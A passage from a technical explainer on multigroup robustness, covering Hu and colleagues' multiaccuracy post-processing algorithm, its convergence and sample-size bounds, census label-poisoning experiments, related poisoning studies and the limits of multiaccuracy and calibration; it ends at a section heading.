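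A larger family of groups combines the advantages of both. Add to the family, for each group C and each rule c in the concept class, the members of C to whom c gives 1 and the members to whom it gives 0. One of these pairs belongs to the true rule. Where the true label is always 1, predictions can only be too low, so the bias in that subgroup equals its rate of wrong predictions, and the same holds where the true label is always 0. Adding the two subgroups' bounds shows that the share of wrong predictions in C is at most

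> (share of C's labels that the adversary changed) + 2ε/s

where s is C's share of the population and ε is the multiaccuracy error. In the first row of the table, with ε = 0.001, this reduces the limit from 40% to 4%.

With 100 groups and 1,000 rules, the enlarged family has about 200,000 groups. The required sample grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so it is less than three times as large as for the original 100. The computation can be much harder, because the learner must now look for errors in every combination of a group and a rule.

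## How can an existing learner be made robust?

Hu and colleagues make a learner robust by correcting its predictor after training. Their Algorithm 1 starts with the predictor returned by any deterministic learner, compares the average prediction with the average label in each group, and shifts the group's predictions where the two differ. In the corrected predictor, each group's average prediction matches its average label in the data received. The predictor also comes from a class small enough for uniform convergence. Theorem 5.8 shows that these two properties are enough to guarantee robustness against a sample adversary.

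### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a sample of n records, a family of N groups and a tolerance ε.

1. Train the base learner on the sample to get a predictor p.
2. For each group C, average y − p(x) over the sample, counting records outside C as zero.
3. If no group's average exceeds ε in absolute value, return p.
4. Otherwise, choose a group that fails this test. Add ε to p(x) for every input x in the group if the predictions are too low, or subtract ε if they are too high.
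5. Replace any prediction below 0 by 0 and any above 1 by 1, then go back to step 2 with the same sample.

The shift in step 4 applies to every input in the group, including those not in the sample. The algorithm therefore can't match the averages by memorising individual records, although its base learner might. Hu and colleagues don't specify which failing group to choose, but any fixed rule, such as choosing the group with the largest error, keeps the algorithm deterministic.

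### A run with two overlapping groups

Suppose the sample has 100 records and the family consists of two groups, A and B. Each of four cells has 25 records: A only (20 positive labels), both groups (15), B only (5), and neither (10). The base learner predicts 0.5 for everyone, the sample's share of positive labels, and ε is 0.05. The table shows the errors (label minus prediction) and the predictions after each step, with the largest error corrected first.

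| Step | Error on A | Error on B | A only | A and B | B only | Neither | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Raise A | 0.075 | −0.0625 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.241 |
| Raise A | 0.05 | −0.075 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.235 |
| Lower B | 0.0625 | −0.05 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.229 |
| Raise A | 0.0375 | −0.0625 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.224 |
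| Lower B | 0.05 | −0.0375 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.219 |

Correcting the predictions for one group changes those for the other because the groups share 25 records. Raising A's predictions twice brings A's error down to the tolerance but increases B's error, and lowering B's predictions then undoes part of the correction to A. After five updates neither error exceeds 0.05, so the algorithm stops.

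The tolerance limits how accurate the result is. The average prediction in A is 0.6, while 70% of its members have label 1. No group in the family contains the people outside both groups, so their prediction stays at 0.5, although only 40% of them have label 1.

Suppose an adversary relabels the 20 negatives among people only in B. The share of positive labels rises to 0.7, and the base learner predicts 0.7 for everyone. The error is 0 on A and 0.05 on B, so the algorithm returns this predictor without updates. The average prediction in A has risen from 0.6 to 0.7, although no record in A has changed. Weighted by A's share of one half, the change is 0.05, compared with 0.1 for the base learner alone. Two predictors that each match A's average to within ε can differ by up to 2ε on the sample, which is 0.1 here. With ε = 0.01 the limit would be 0.02, while the base learner would still move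 by 0.1.

### Why the algorithm stops

In the run, the squared error falls with every update. Hu and colleagues prove in Lemma B.4 that each update lowers the sample's average squared error by at least ε².

Suppose the predictions in C are too low, with an error e greater than ε. For a record in C with residual r = y − p(x), raising the prediction by ε changes the squared error from r² to (r − ε)², which is a decrease of 2εr − ε². Let s be C's share of the sample. Averaged over all records, the decrease is

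> 2εe − sε² ≥ 2ε² − ε² = ε²

because e is greater than ε and s is at most 1. If the predictions are too high, the same calculation applies with the signs reversed. Clipping can only help, since every label is 0 or 1 and moving a prediction back into that range brings it closer to the label. For the first update in the run, the formula gives 2 × 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.0025 = 0.00875, which agrees with the table.

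The average squared error starts no higher than 1 and can't fall below 0, so there are at most 1/ε² updates (Lemma B.5), or 400 for ε = 0.05. If the base predictor's squared error is L, there are at most L/ε² updates, which is 100 in the example. When the algorithm stops, every group has passed the test in step 3, so the predictor is empirically multiaccurate with error ε (Lemma B.3).

A larger step would often be faster. In the example, raising A's predictions by 0.2 at the start would have matched its average label in one step. But the size of that step depends on the data. A fixed step leaves only two possible updates for each group, and the sample bound relies on this limit.

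### How many records it needs

Lemma B.6 establishes uniform convergence by counting the predictors that the algorithm could return on any dataset. If the base learner can return |P| different predictors, there are |P| starting points. Each update is one of 2N shifts, and there are at most 1/ε² updates, so the algorithm has at most about

> |P| × (2N)^(1/ε²)

possible outputs. Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over all outputs and all groups then give uniform convergence with error ε and failure probability δ when

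> n ≥ [ln|P| + (1/ε² + 1)·ln(2N) + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

With both errors equal to ε, Theorem 5.8 then implies Theorem 6.1. The algorithm is multigroup robust with slack (3 + m/n)ε, where m is the size of the edited sample, and it is multiaccurate with error 3ε on unedited data.

With 100 groups, a million base predictors, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the three terms in the numerator are about 14, 2,125 and 3. Dividing their sum by 0.005 gives about 428,000 records. If the adversary keeps the sample the same size, the slack is 0.2, so the guarantee doesn't protect groups that make up 20% of the population or less. Reducing the slack to 0.05 requires ε = 0.0125 and about 109 million records.

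The million base predictors account for fewer than 3,000 of the 428,000 records, but a more flexible learner can make up most of the bound. A small neural network with 10,000 32-bit weights has up to 2^320,000 settings, which by this count would add about 44 million records at ε = 0.05.

### The gap to the rate for a shift adversary

The sample size grows as 1/ε⁴, so halving the slack ε takes about 16 times as many records. One factor of 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the other from the number of updates. Against a shift adversary, the sample size grows only as (log N)/ε².

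Part of the difference arises because the proof counts every order of the updates as a separate output. It does this because clipping can make the order matter. With ε = 0.05, a prediction of 0.98 ends at 0.95 if it goes up and then down, but at 0.98 if it goes down and then up.

A variant that Hu and colleagues don't consider avoids this by keeping an unclipped total h(x), the base prediction plus all shifts so far, and clipping h(x) only to obtain the prediction p(x). The result then depends only on the base predictor and the net number of shifts for each group.

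The variant also makes at most 1/ε² updates. The proof replaces each record's squared error with 2Φ(h) − 2yh, where Φ is a function whose slope at h is p, the value of h clipped to the range from 0 to 1. As long as h stays in that range, this quantity differs from the squared error only by a constant. Its slope is −2(y − p), which changes at most twice as fast as h, so each update lowers the sample average by at least 2ε² − ε² = ε², as before. The average starts at most 1 above its minimum.

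The possible corrections now correspond to lists of N integers whose absolute values add up to at most 1/ε². For 100 groups and ε = 0.0125, the logarithm of the number of such lists is about 580, compared with about 33,900 for the logarithm of (2N)^(1/ε²). The table compares the sample sizes the proofs require for 100 groups and δ = 0.05. The last two columns assume a million base predictors and m = n.

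| Slack | Shift adversary, online learner | Sample adversary, Algorithm 1 | Sample adversary, clipping only on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7,200 | 428,000 | 65,000 |
| 0.05 | 115,000 | 109 million | 1.9 million |
| 0.01 | 2.9 million | 68 billion | 74 million |

For a fixed number of groups, the variant's sample size grows only slightly faster than 1/ε². But if the number of groups is much larger than 1/ε², the two counts differ much less, and the bound still grows roughly as (log N)/ε⁴.

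No later work appears to close this gap for large families. Research since 2024 has found better rates for conditions stricter than multiaccuracy, but only for independent draws. According to Lu and colleagues, even multicalibration takes only on the order of (log N)/ε² + 1/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, unless the family is very small. The upper bound in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* comes from an online learner, which a sample adversary can defeat by exploiting the order of the records.

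The nearest result for edited samples is by Blanc, whose learner for nasty classification noise tolerates an adversary that relabels records after seeing them. It needs on the order of d/ε⁴ samples, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the VC dimension of the concept class and ε is the error beyond the noise rate. The learner uses majority votes among on the order of 1/ε² rules, so its sample size probably has the same two sources as Algorithm 1's. Blanc bounds the error by the total fraction of bad labels and doesn't give bounds for each group. No known lower bound shows that 1/ε⁴ is necessary.

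### What happens to accuracy

A multiaccurate predictor can still predict poorly for individuals, so the corrections should preserve the base learner's accuracy. Corollary 6.2 in Hu and colleagues shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the corrections increase the average squared error over the population by at most 2ε when the data are unedited. The sample size stated with the corollary omits δ, but the one from Lemma B.6 is sufficient.

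The proof follows from Lemma B.4. The squared error on the sample never rises, and for both the base predictor and the corrected one, the population value is within ε of the sample value. Theorem B.7 includes the gain from the updates as well. After k updates, the population's squared error is at most

> squared error of the base predictor + 2ε − kε²

More than 2/ε updates therefore guarantee an improvement, which means more than 40 updates when ε = 0.05. A base learner with large errors on many groups is likely to benefit, while one that already passes the test in step 3 doesn't change.

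The guarantee is weak for moderate ε. At ε = 0.05, it allows the squared error to rise by 0.1, while predicting 0.5 for everyone has a squared error of only 0.25. The guarantee also doesn't cover the number of correct yes/no decisions, which can fall if a shift moves predictions across the decision threshold.

### Finding a group that fails

Step 2 of the algorithm checks every group. With 100 groups, 428,000 records and 400 updates, this takes about 17 billion additions, which is easy for an ordinary computer. But if the groups are all the intersections of forty yes/no attributes, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ of them. The sample bound at ε = 0.05 then grows only to about 3.6 million records, but checking the groups one by one becomes impossible.

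The task is then to find a group whose membership correlates with the residuals y − p(x) without listing every group. A *weak agnostic learner* with parameters α and β, where β < α, does this approximately. Whenever some group has an error of at least α, the learner returns a function h, with values between −1 and 1, for which the average of h(x)·(y − p(x)) is at least β. h doesn't have to be a group in the family.

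Such learners usually expect labels of 1 and −1, not residuals. We can enter a record with residual r twice, once with label 1 and weight (1 + r)/2 and once with label −1 and weight (1 − r)/2. The weighted average of the two labels is r.

The algorithm then adds βh(x) to each prediction and clips the result. By the same calculation as before, this lowers the squared error by at least 2β² − β² = β², so there are at most 1/β² updates. When the learner finds no such h, every group's error is below α. Casacuberta and colleagues also give the number of calls as order 1/β² for multiaccuracy, and as order 1/(α²β⁴) for multicalibration.

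A weak learner with a small β requires more data as well as more computation. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, there may be 10,000 updates instead of 400. In the sample bound, 1/β² replaces 1/ε² in the exponent, and the number of functions that the learner can return replaces the number of groups. If the learner can return as many functions as there were possible shifts, the bound becomes at least 25 times as large.

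Calling an (α, β) weak learner more times can't make up for a large α. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that such a learner can't in general be used to reach a multiaccuracy error below α/2. They also show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no general method converts it into one that detects smaller correlations. For rich families, the hard part is finding an efficient weak learner.

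### Regression as a shortcut

For a moderate number of groups, ordinary regression can replace the search. Casacuberta and colleagues note that minimising squared loss, or fitting a generalised linear model such as logistic regression, over the functions that define the groups yields a multiaccurate predictor. This works because, at the best fit, the residuals multiplied by any feature sum to zero. If a feature is 1 for members of C and 0 for everyone else, the average prediction in C therefore equals the average outcome in C on the sample.

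In the example with 100 records, we can fit least squares with a constant and one indicator for each group. When the adversary relabels the 20 negatives outside A, the prediction falls from 0.8 to 0.6 for people only in A. It rises from 0.6 to 0.8 for people in both groups, from 0.2 to 0.8 for people only in B, and from 0.4 to 0.6 for people in neither. The average prediction in A stays at 0.7.

The model needs an indicator for every group in the family. Separate indicators for women and for people over 65 don't guarantee the right average for women over 65. A penalty on large weights, which many software packages add by default, breaks the exact match. Least squares can also produce predictions outside 0 to 1, and clipping them may change the group averages. Because the model has a weight for every group, standard uniform convergence bounds grow in proportion to N rather than log N.

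A more accurate model doesn't necessarily predict group averages better. In *Multicalibration Boosting*, Ye and Li (2026) simulated data with two binary attributes and compared a random forest with a linear model. The forest often had lower overall squared error but could still have larger biases within groups. The linear model's biases grew when they left the group indicators out of the models.

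For large families, Ye and Li describe a general post-processor that fits a regression or a decision tree to the current residuals and uses the fitted function as the next correction. It fits candidate corrections on one part of the data, chooses the one with the largest violation on another part, and stops when that violation is small. They find that too many corrections can hurt accuracy, so stopping early is important.

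Their method is designed for accuracy on independent draws, and Theorem 6.1 doesn't cover it. If the fitted function misses a failing group, the algorithm may stop while that group's average is still wrong. Changes to records outside the group can cause such a miss because they affect the fit for everyone.

### Fresh data

Earlier algorithms for multiaccuracy, including the post-processor by Kim and colleagues, draw fresh data for each update or use special techniques to reuse data safely. Hu and colleagues compare these algorithms to the original boosting algorithm of 1990, and compare their own to AdaBoost, a later boosting algorithm that reuses a single dataset.

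An algorithm must reuse the whole sample to be robust against a sample adversary. Definition 4.1 counts the records the adversary adds, deletes or relabels but ignores their order, so the adversary can reorder the sample freely. Suppose an algorithm takes a new batch from the sample for each update, and the adversary moves all positive members of C to the end. The early batches contain only negative members of C, so the algorithm lowers its predictions for C until they pass the test, and then stops. The average prediction in C is then far too low, although the adversary hasn't changed any records. Algorithm 1 computes its averages over the whole sample, so the order can affect it only through the base learner, and the final predictor must match the group averages regardless.

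If the base learner's training data are no longer available, for example because the model came from an outside supplier, one can run steps 2 to 5 on a new sample instead. Hu and colleagues state that the accuracy guarantee still holds, but that robustness against a sample adversary then holds only for the new sample. In Definition 4.1, S and S' are now the clean and edited versions of that sample, and the bound counts only the edits made to it.

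If the new sample is clean, the corrected predictor is multiaccurate on the real population with error 3ε, even if the original training data were badly corrupted in every group. A modest set of carefully checked records can therefore repair the group averages of a model trained on a large, unreliable dataset. But if the new sample contains false records about C, the corrections will bias the predictions for C, even if the base model was accurate on C.

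Hu and colleagues show that the whole procedure is robust to a shift adversary if it uses fresh data from the same distribution as the training data. The final predictor is then multiaccurate on that distribution, and Lemma 5.4 applies.

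## What happened when it was tried on census data?

Hu and colleagues tested their method on census records from Louisiana. They changed the labels of white men in the training data and measured the effect on predictions for other groups. With ordinary logistic regression, the average prediction for white women rose by about 3 percentage points, although their records had not changed. With Algorithm 1, the correction procedure, it rose by about 0.2 points.

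### The two tests

Hu and colleagues used American Community Survey records for three tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 (20,667 people), has a job (43,589) or has public health coverage (16,879). The groups are combinations of sex and race. For each task, they trained logistic regression, a decision tree, nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar training records), XGBoost (which adds up the predictions of many small trees) and a two-layer neural network, each with and without Algorithm 1.

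The first test changed each label of 0 among white men to 1 with a fixed probability, the noise rate, and raised this rate in steps to 0.7. Another version of the test changed the labels of white women instead.

The second test adapts an attack from *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020), which adds mislabelled records to damage predictions for one chosen group. Hu and colleagues restricted the attacker to records from outside that group. When the target was white women, the attacker added mislabelled records of white men, up to eight copies of each, from parts of the data where white women also appear.

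In both tests the records of white women stay the same, so under Definition 4.1 their average prediction can move by no more than the slack.

### Results for white women

The table gives the signed group error for white women on the income task, in percentage points. The error here is prediction minus label, so a positive number means the predictions are too high.

| Method | Clean data | Noise rate 0.1 | Noise rate 0.2 | Noise rate 0.5 | Noise rate 0.7 | Eight copies added |
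|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| With label sanitization | −0.17 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 1.04 | 1.62 | 1.97 |
| Robust logistic regression | 8.06 | 7.94 | 7.93 | 7.91 | 7.89 | 7.88 |
| With Algorithm 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

The test labels stay the same, so any change along a row comes from a change in the average prediction. At a noise rate of 0.7, the figure for logistic regression has changed by 0.99 points and the figure for the corrected model by 0.06. If the sexes are spread evenly across races, white women make up about 35% of the data, and dividing by that share gives the figures of 3 and 0.2 points per member.

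The two other methods in the table are existing defences against bad data. Label sanitization repairs suspicious labels by looking at neighbouring records. Its error is smaller than the base models' at low noise, and Hu and colleagues describe it as more robust there. But its error starts below zero and moves at least as far as that of plain logistic regression at every noise rate. It moves 0.21 points against 0.20 at a rate of 0.1, and 1.79 against 0.99 at 0.7. Its advantage at low noise therefore seems to come from a lucky starting point. If the neighbours of a white woman's record include mislabelled white men, the repair can spread their errors to her label.

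Robust logistic regression, which is meant to limit the effect of outliers, has the opposite problem. Its predictions are fairly stable, moving by less than 0.2 points in either test, but they are inaccurate even on clean data, where predictions for white women are about 23 points too high per member. Hu and colleagues reject the method because its error is an order of magnitude larger than that of the others. It is a real example of a predictor that, like the constant prediction of 0.5, is robust but not multiaccurate.

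### Accuracy

Algorithm 1 reduced accuracy little, if at all. At a noise rate of 0.7, yes/no decisions for white women were correct 76% of the time with the algorithm and 77% without it. On clean data, both figures were 73%. On the employment task, the algorithm sometimes made logistic regression more accurate for Black men and women.

However, accuracy is a poor measure of the harm in these tests. Logistic regression became more accurate for white women as the noise increased, while its average prediction for them got worse. Robust logistic regression had the highest accuracy on clean data, 76%, despite its bias of 23 points. Hu and colleagues chose the decision threshold on a held-out validation set, and a higher threshold can compensate when all predictions are too high. This depends on good validation data. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025),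 a study of breast-density classification from mammograms, found that subgroup performance differed notably depending on whether the threshold came from an unbiased validation set.

### Which models were vulnerable

On the income task, logistic regression, nearest neighbours and the neural network all became biased for groups whose records were unchanged. The second test also affected Black men and women, whom it didn't target. On the health-coverage task, relabelling significantly affected other groups only for logistic regression. The decision tree and XGBoost were already nearly robust on all three tasks.

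Hu and colleagues also used two datasets from outside the census. In law-school records, where 89% of people passed the bar exam, they changed labels from 1 to 0, which again badly affected logistic regression. In a bank's marketing records, they changed the labels of mobile-phone customers aged 18 to 29, and this altered predictions for older mobile-phone customers and for landline customers of the same age. Algorithm 1 kept errors low for the unaltered groups in both datasets.

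Logistic regression is vulnerable because it has a weight for race and a weight for sex, but none for the combination "white man" unless someone adds that feature. It can fit the raised labels of white men only by changing weights that also apply to white women or to Black men.

Predictions for women of other races should move in the opposite direction. If the model has an indicator for sex and no penalty on its weights, its average prediction for all women must match their average label in the training data. No woman's label changed, so any rise for white women requires an equal total fall for other women. These other women make up about 14% of the data, so a fall of 0.99 points over the whole population would average about 7 points within their group. The scale of the plot in *Multigroup Robustness* extends down to about −1 point, which is consistent with the 0.99-point estimate.

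Hu and colleagues say both tree-based models are robust because a decision tree can split on race and sex and then treat each group separately. They didn't limit the tree's depth, and Algorithm 1 left the tree unchanged. A tree that grows until it reproduces nearly every training label has no group errors on the training data for the algorithm to correct. But matching the training sample doesn't guarantee stability in the population, and trees of unlimited depth are too rich a class for the uniform convergence that Theorem 5.8 requires. Hu and colleagues don't report a run without the race and sex features, which would show whether the splits on group membership explain the result.

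Changing one group's labels from 0 to 1 biased predictions for other groups in the opposite direction from changing them from 1 to 0. Randomly flipping white men's labels had much less effect. Flipping a fraction σ of labels changes a group's positive rate r by σ(1 − 2r), which is close to zero when r is near one half, so the flips may largely have cancelled out. Altering Black men's labels had a smaller effect than altering white men's because there are fewer Black men in the data.

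### How much the experiments show

The experiments show clearly that spillover happens in ordinary models and that Algorithm 1 can remove most of it. They are a much weaker test of the theory's main advantage, its protection of many overlapping groups, because the main results cover four groups that don't overlap (white and Black men and women). Training a separate model for each group would also have kept white men's labels from affecting predictions for anyone else. Logistic regression with an indicator for each group would have done the same for average predictions in each group. Hu and colleagues don't compare Algorithm 1 with either method.

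The tests also use less than the full power of a sample adversary. They relabel records at random and add records from held-out data, so neither attack depends on what is in the training sample.

The theorem does not explain the good results either, because the samples are far too small for it. With six groups and 20,667 records, the smallest tolerance that the sample bound for Algorithm 1 allows is about 0.09, even if the base learner could return only one predictor. The slack is then about 0.35, which is white women's entire share of the population. The observed movement of 0.0006 is hundreds of times smaller. This is encouraging for practice, but it is not guaranteed to hold for another dataset or a cleverer attack.

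The main comparisons leave out Asian residents, so small groups remain untested. All the census data come from one state, and no independent replication appears to have been published.

### Attacks on a group through its own records

The original attack by Jagielski and colleagues gives some evidence on larger models. It adds mislabelled records from the target group itself and is designed to minimize *collateral damage*, the loss of accuracy for everyone else. In an older census income dataset, adding two such records for every real one reduced accuracy for Black women with a high-school education from 91.4% to 76.7%.

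Multigroup robustness protects a group from bad data about other groups, but it does not defend against these attacks because it lets a group's predictions follow the group's own labels. Jagielski and colleagues prove a related impossibility result, that a learner that decides separately for each subpopulation, using only that subpopulation's data, is always vulnerable to such attacks.

*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) found that poisoning tended to do more damage inside the target group when the model was larger, based on 1,626 runs. Most experiments flipped up to two thirds of a subgroup's labels, and some flipped up to four fifths. For one subgroup of 314 internet comments, accuracy fell by 2 points in the smallest language model and by 82 points in a larger one. The smallest subgroups were hard to poison in any model, apparently because the models didn't generalise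 from the few altered records to the rest of the group.

In Jagielski and colleagues' measurements, larger models did not reduce collateral damage, meaning harm to people outside the target group. A reduction might be expected if larger models learn more separate rules for each group. The table shows averages over the five worst-hit target groups, with one record added for each real one.

| Task | Loss outside the target group, smaller model | Loss outside the target group, larger model |
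|---|---|---|
| Classifying objects in photographs | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Classifying faces by gender | 0.3 points | 2.9 points |
| Judging film reviews | −0.29 points | 0.53 points |

The comparison is imperfect because the worst-hit groups differ between models and the attacks on larger models were more successful. Some outsiders could also have lost much more than the average. An average loss of 1.4 points over all outsiders could be a loss of 14 points for a tenth of them and none for the rest.

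### Medical images

Medical studies suggest that spillover depends on how easily a model can tell the groups apart. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment that mislabelled 25% of the positive patients in one group as negative and tested the resulting models on clean data. Accuracy didn't fall significantly for either group when the groups were hard to distinguish in the images, but the mislabelled group lost more accuracy when they were easy to distinguish.

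In one dataset, with groups defined by sex, accuracy also fell significantly for the group whose labels were correct. The proposed explanation is that the model learned a separate rule for each sex, which left that group with less data to learn from. If so, bad data in one group can hurt other groups in a second way, by making that group's data less useful to them.

One way to try to protect groups is to hide membership from the model. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) did this for lung-cancer prediction from CT scans by removing demographic information from the numerical summaries of the scans. Flipping the labels of one sex widened the gap in error rates between the sexes with the original summaries, but the gap stayed small with the altered ones. The other sex may still have been harmed, because a model that can't distinguish the sexes may spread the damage over both, which multigroup robustness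 is supposed to prevent.

### Language models

Evidence from language models is less direct, because researchers have mostly changed the training for one topic and looked at answers about others. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three relatively small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) on questions designed to reduce gender stereotyping, then tested them on nine kinds of social bias. Overall accuracy rose for every kind in all three models. But accuracy on physical appearance fell significantly in all three on questions that don't contain enough information for an answer, where the right response is "unknown". One model also got worse at such questions on sexual orientation and disability.

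The training data here were meant to be helpful, so spillover can happen without bad data. The rise in overall accuracy is harder to interpret because one model had often failed to answer in the required format before training. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate learning about bias from learning the test's format.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) reports similar side effects in ten models. Reducing one of four kinds of bias (race, religion, gender or profession) frequently made another worse. The results show that models use shared internal mechanisms for these topics. They don't show how far the effects of bad records about one group would spread, because the study changed prompts, internal activations or a few weights rather than the training data.

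*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) did alter training data. A small number of poisoned examples in African American Vernacular English made two models produce more racial stereotypes, particularly in response to prompts in that dialect, and the larger model was affected more. This is closer to the attack by Jagielski and colleagues, which harms the group represented in the poisoned data, than to a direct test of multigroup robustness. Such a test would keep the training text about one group fixed, corrupt the text about others, and measure how far the model's predictions for the first group move. No one appears to have published one for a large language model.

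## What if stable group averages are not enough?

Multigroup robustness limits how far a group's average prediction can move. Individual predictions, and decisions based on them, can still change completely while the average stays the same. Two stricter conditions, *calibrated multiaccuracy* and *multicalibration*, rule out some of these failures but require more data.

### Changes that cancel inside a group

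Suppose half the members of C have label 1, each input in C has a fixed label, and a data-entry error reverses every label in C. The label term is zero because C has as many positives as before, and the covariate term is zero because no input has changed. A model that reproduces its training labels still predicts one half on average over C, as the definition requires, but its accuracy on C falls from 100% to zero.

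Here the group's own labels changed, but cancellation can also hide damage that comes from outside the group. Suppose a yes/no feature z is 1 for half of C and for half of everyone else, and each person's label is the opposite of z. C makes up 20% of the population. The base learner chooses between "predict z" and "predict the opposite of z", so on clean data it learns to predict the opposite of z and is right about everyone. An adversary then reverses all labels outside C. "Predict z" now fits 80% of the records, so the base learner switches to it, and every prediction in C becomes wrong although no record in C has changed.

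Algorithm 1 doesn't fix this if the family contains only C and the whole population, because the average prediction and the average label are one half in both. It does if the family also includes the members of C with z = 1. These members all have label 0, so the algorithm must bring their average prediction close to 0. To keep C's average prediction at one half, it must then bring the average prediction for the rest of C close to 1.

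### Subgroups outside the family

A subgroup that isn't in the family has no bound of its own. Suppose the family contains women, men, people over 65 and people under 65, and each combination of sex and age makes up a quarter of the population. If predictions rise by 0.2 for women over 65 and men under 65, and fall by 0.2 for everyone else, the average for each listed group stays the same, because predictions rise for half of its members and fall for the other half.

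Some unlisted subgroups are protected indirectly. If the family contains both C and a part of C, the rest of C also has a bound, equal to the sum of the bounds for those two groups. Because predictions lie between 0 and 1, an average near either end also limits the averages of large subgroups. For example, if the average prediction in C stays at 0.05, a subgroup with half of C's members can't average more than 0.1. Any other subgroup has to be added to the family, which requires little extra data, but someone has to think of the subgroup first.

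### Predictions near a threshold

Adding subgroups doesn't protect decisions that depend on a threshold. Suppose a clinic treats everyone whose prediction is above 0.5, and every prediction in C falls from 0.51 to 0.49. If C makes up 30% of the population, its weighted average moves by 0.006, which is within a slack of 0.01. The weighted averages of its subgroups move by even less. But the clinic, which previously treated everyone in C, now treats none of them.

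Correcting an average can even make decisions worse. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) shows this with an example of two equally common kinds of patient, one always healthy and the other always ill. Suppose a model predicts a 0.4 probability of illness for the healthy patients and 0.2 for the ill ones. A hospital with a treatment threshold of 0.5 treats neither, so it is wrong about half the patients. The average prediction is 0.3 and the average label is 0.5, so a correction adds 0.2 to both predictions. This raises them to 0.6 and 0.4, and the hospital now treats the healthy patients but not the ill ones. The average squared error falls from 0.40 to 0.36, but the hospital is now wrong about every patient.

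The correction in the example comes from an earlier procedure for making two models agree. Algorithm 1 would make nearly the same correction. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would raise the predictions to 0.55 and 0.35, which lead to the same decisions.

### Right averages without any signal

An earlier example with an adversary showed that a multiaccurate predictor can be useless for predicting individual labels. This can also happen on clean data, when the groups leave out an attribute that affects the label. In an example from Casacuberta and colleagues, each input includes three fair coin flips, and the label is 1 if at least two are heads. Groups may depend on the first two flips but not on the third. The predictor applies the majority rule after reversing the result of the third flip.

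| First two coins | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 1 | 1 |
| Both tails | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 if the third coin is heads | 1 if the third coin is tails |

This predictor is perfectly multiaccurate. It is always right when the first two coins match. When they differ, it is always wrong, even though half the labels and half the predictions are 1. Overall, it is right half the time. Exactly half the people with a prediction of 1 have label 1, as do exactly half of those with a prediction of 0, so no adjustment of the predictions can extract any information about the labels. By contrast, guessing 1 whenever the first coin is heads is right 75% of the time.

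Casacuberta and colleagues measure performance by *correlation*, which for yes/no guesses is the share that are right minus the share that are wrong. The first coin has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, which is the threshold for a guarantee. If some rule in the class has a correlation α above 1/2, any perfectly multiaccurate predictor has a correlation of at least 2α − 1.

Blanc's proof of a link between multiaccuracy and optimal error explains this limit. If a rule differs from the labels at rate η, random predictions drawn from a multiaccurate predictor differ from the rule at a rate of at most η, and so from the labels at a rate of at most 2η. If the rule is right 90% of the time, the predictions are therefore right at least 80% of the time. But if the rule is right only 75% of the time, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss.

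Under standard cryptographic assumptions, Casacuberta and colleagues obtain failures similar to the coin example for essentially any family of groups whose membership a computer can check efficiently. They replace the third coin with a pseudorandom bit that is indistinguishable from a coin flip using any group in the family.

In every group, the useless predictor's average prediction equals the average true label. An algorithm could therefore return a perfect predictor when trained on clean data and the useless one when trained on altered data, without changing any group's average prediction.

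### Adding calibration

A predictor is *calibrated* if its predictions match the actual rates, so that, for example, 70% of the people with a prediction of 0.7 have label 1. To measure the *calibration error*, we average y − p(x) over the population for each prediction value, counting people with any other prediction as zero, and add up the absolute values of these averages. In the example with three coins, each of the two prediction values contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5.

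Calibration alone is easy to achieve and may be just as uninformative, since a predictor that gives everyone the overall average is calibrated. *Calibrated multiaccuracy* with error τ requires both the calibration error over the whole population and the multiaccuracy error to be at most τ. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that this combination is much stronger than either part. If we predict 1 whenever p(x) is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, the correlation with the labels is within 4τ of the best rule in the class. This is strong agnostic learning, and the proof has two steps:

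1. If a rule in the class has correlation α with the labels, multiaccuracy requires the predictions to reflect it. Their average distance from 1/2 must therefore be at least α/2 − τ.
2. Calibration makes that distance informative, since people with a prediction of 0.8 really do have label 1 about 80% of the time. Rounding the predictions to 0 or 1 therefore gives a correlation of at least twice the average distance from 1/2, minus 2τ.

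Together these give at least α − 4τ. If some rule is right 75% of the time and τ = 0.01, the rounded predictions are right at least 73% of the time.

This guarantee covers the whole population, so it can hold despite errors within a group. Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and in each group the prediction is 0.4 for half the members and 0.6 for the other half.

| Group | Positive rate among people with prediction 0.4 | Positive rate among people with prediction 0.6 |
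|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 20% | 80% |
| Both together | 40% | 60% |

The predictor is calibrated overall, and its average prediction in each group matches the group's average label of one half. But in group A, people with the higher prediction are less likely to have label 1.

*Multicalibration* rules this out by requiring calibration within every group in the family. Its error is the largest calibration error of any group, where people outside the group contribute zero. In the example, A has an error of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.1. Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, because the absolute value of a sum of errors is never larger than the sum of their absolute values.

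### What calibration costs

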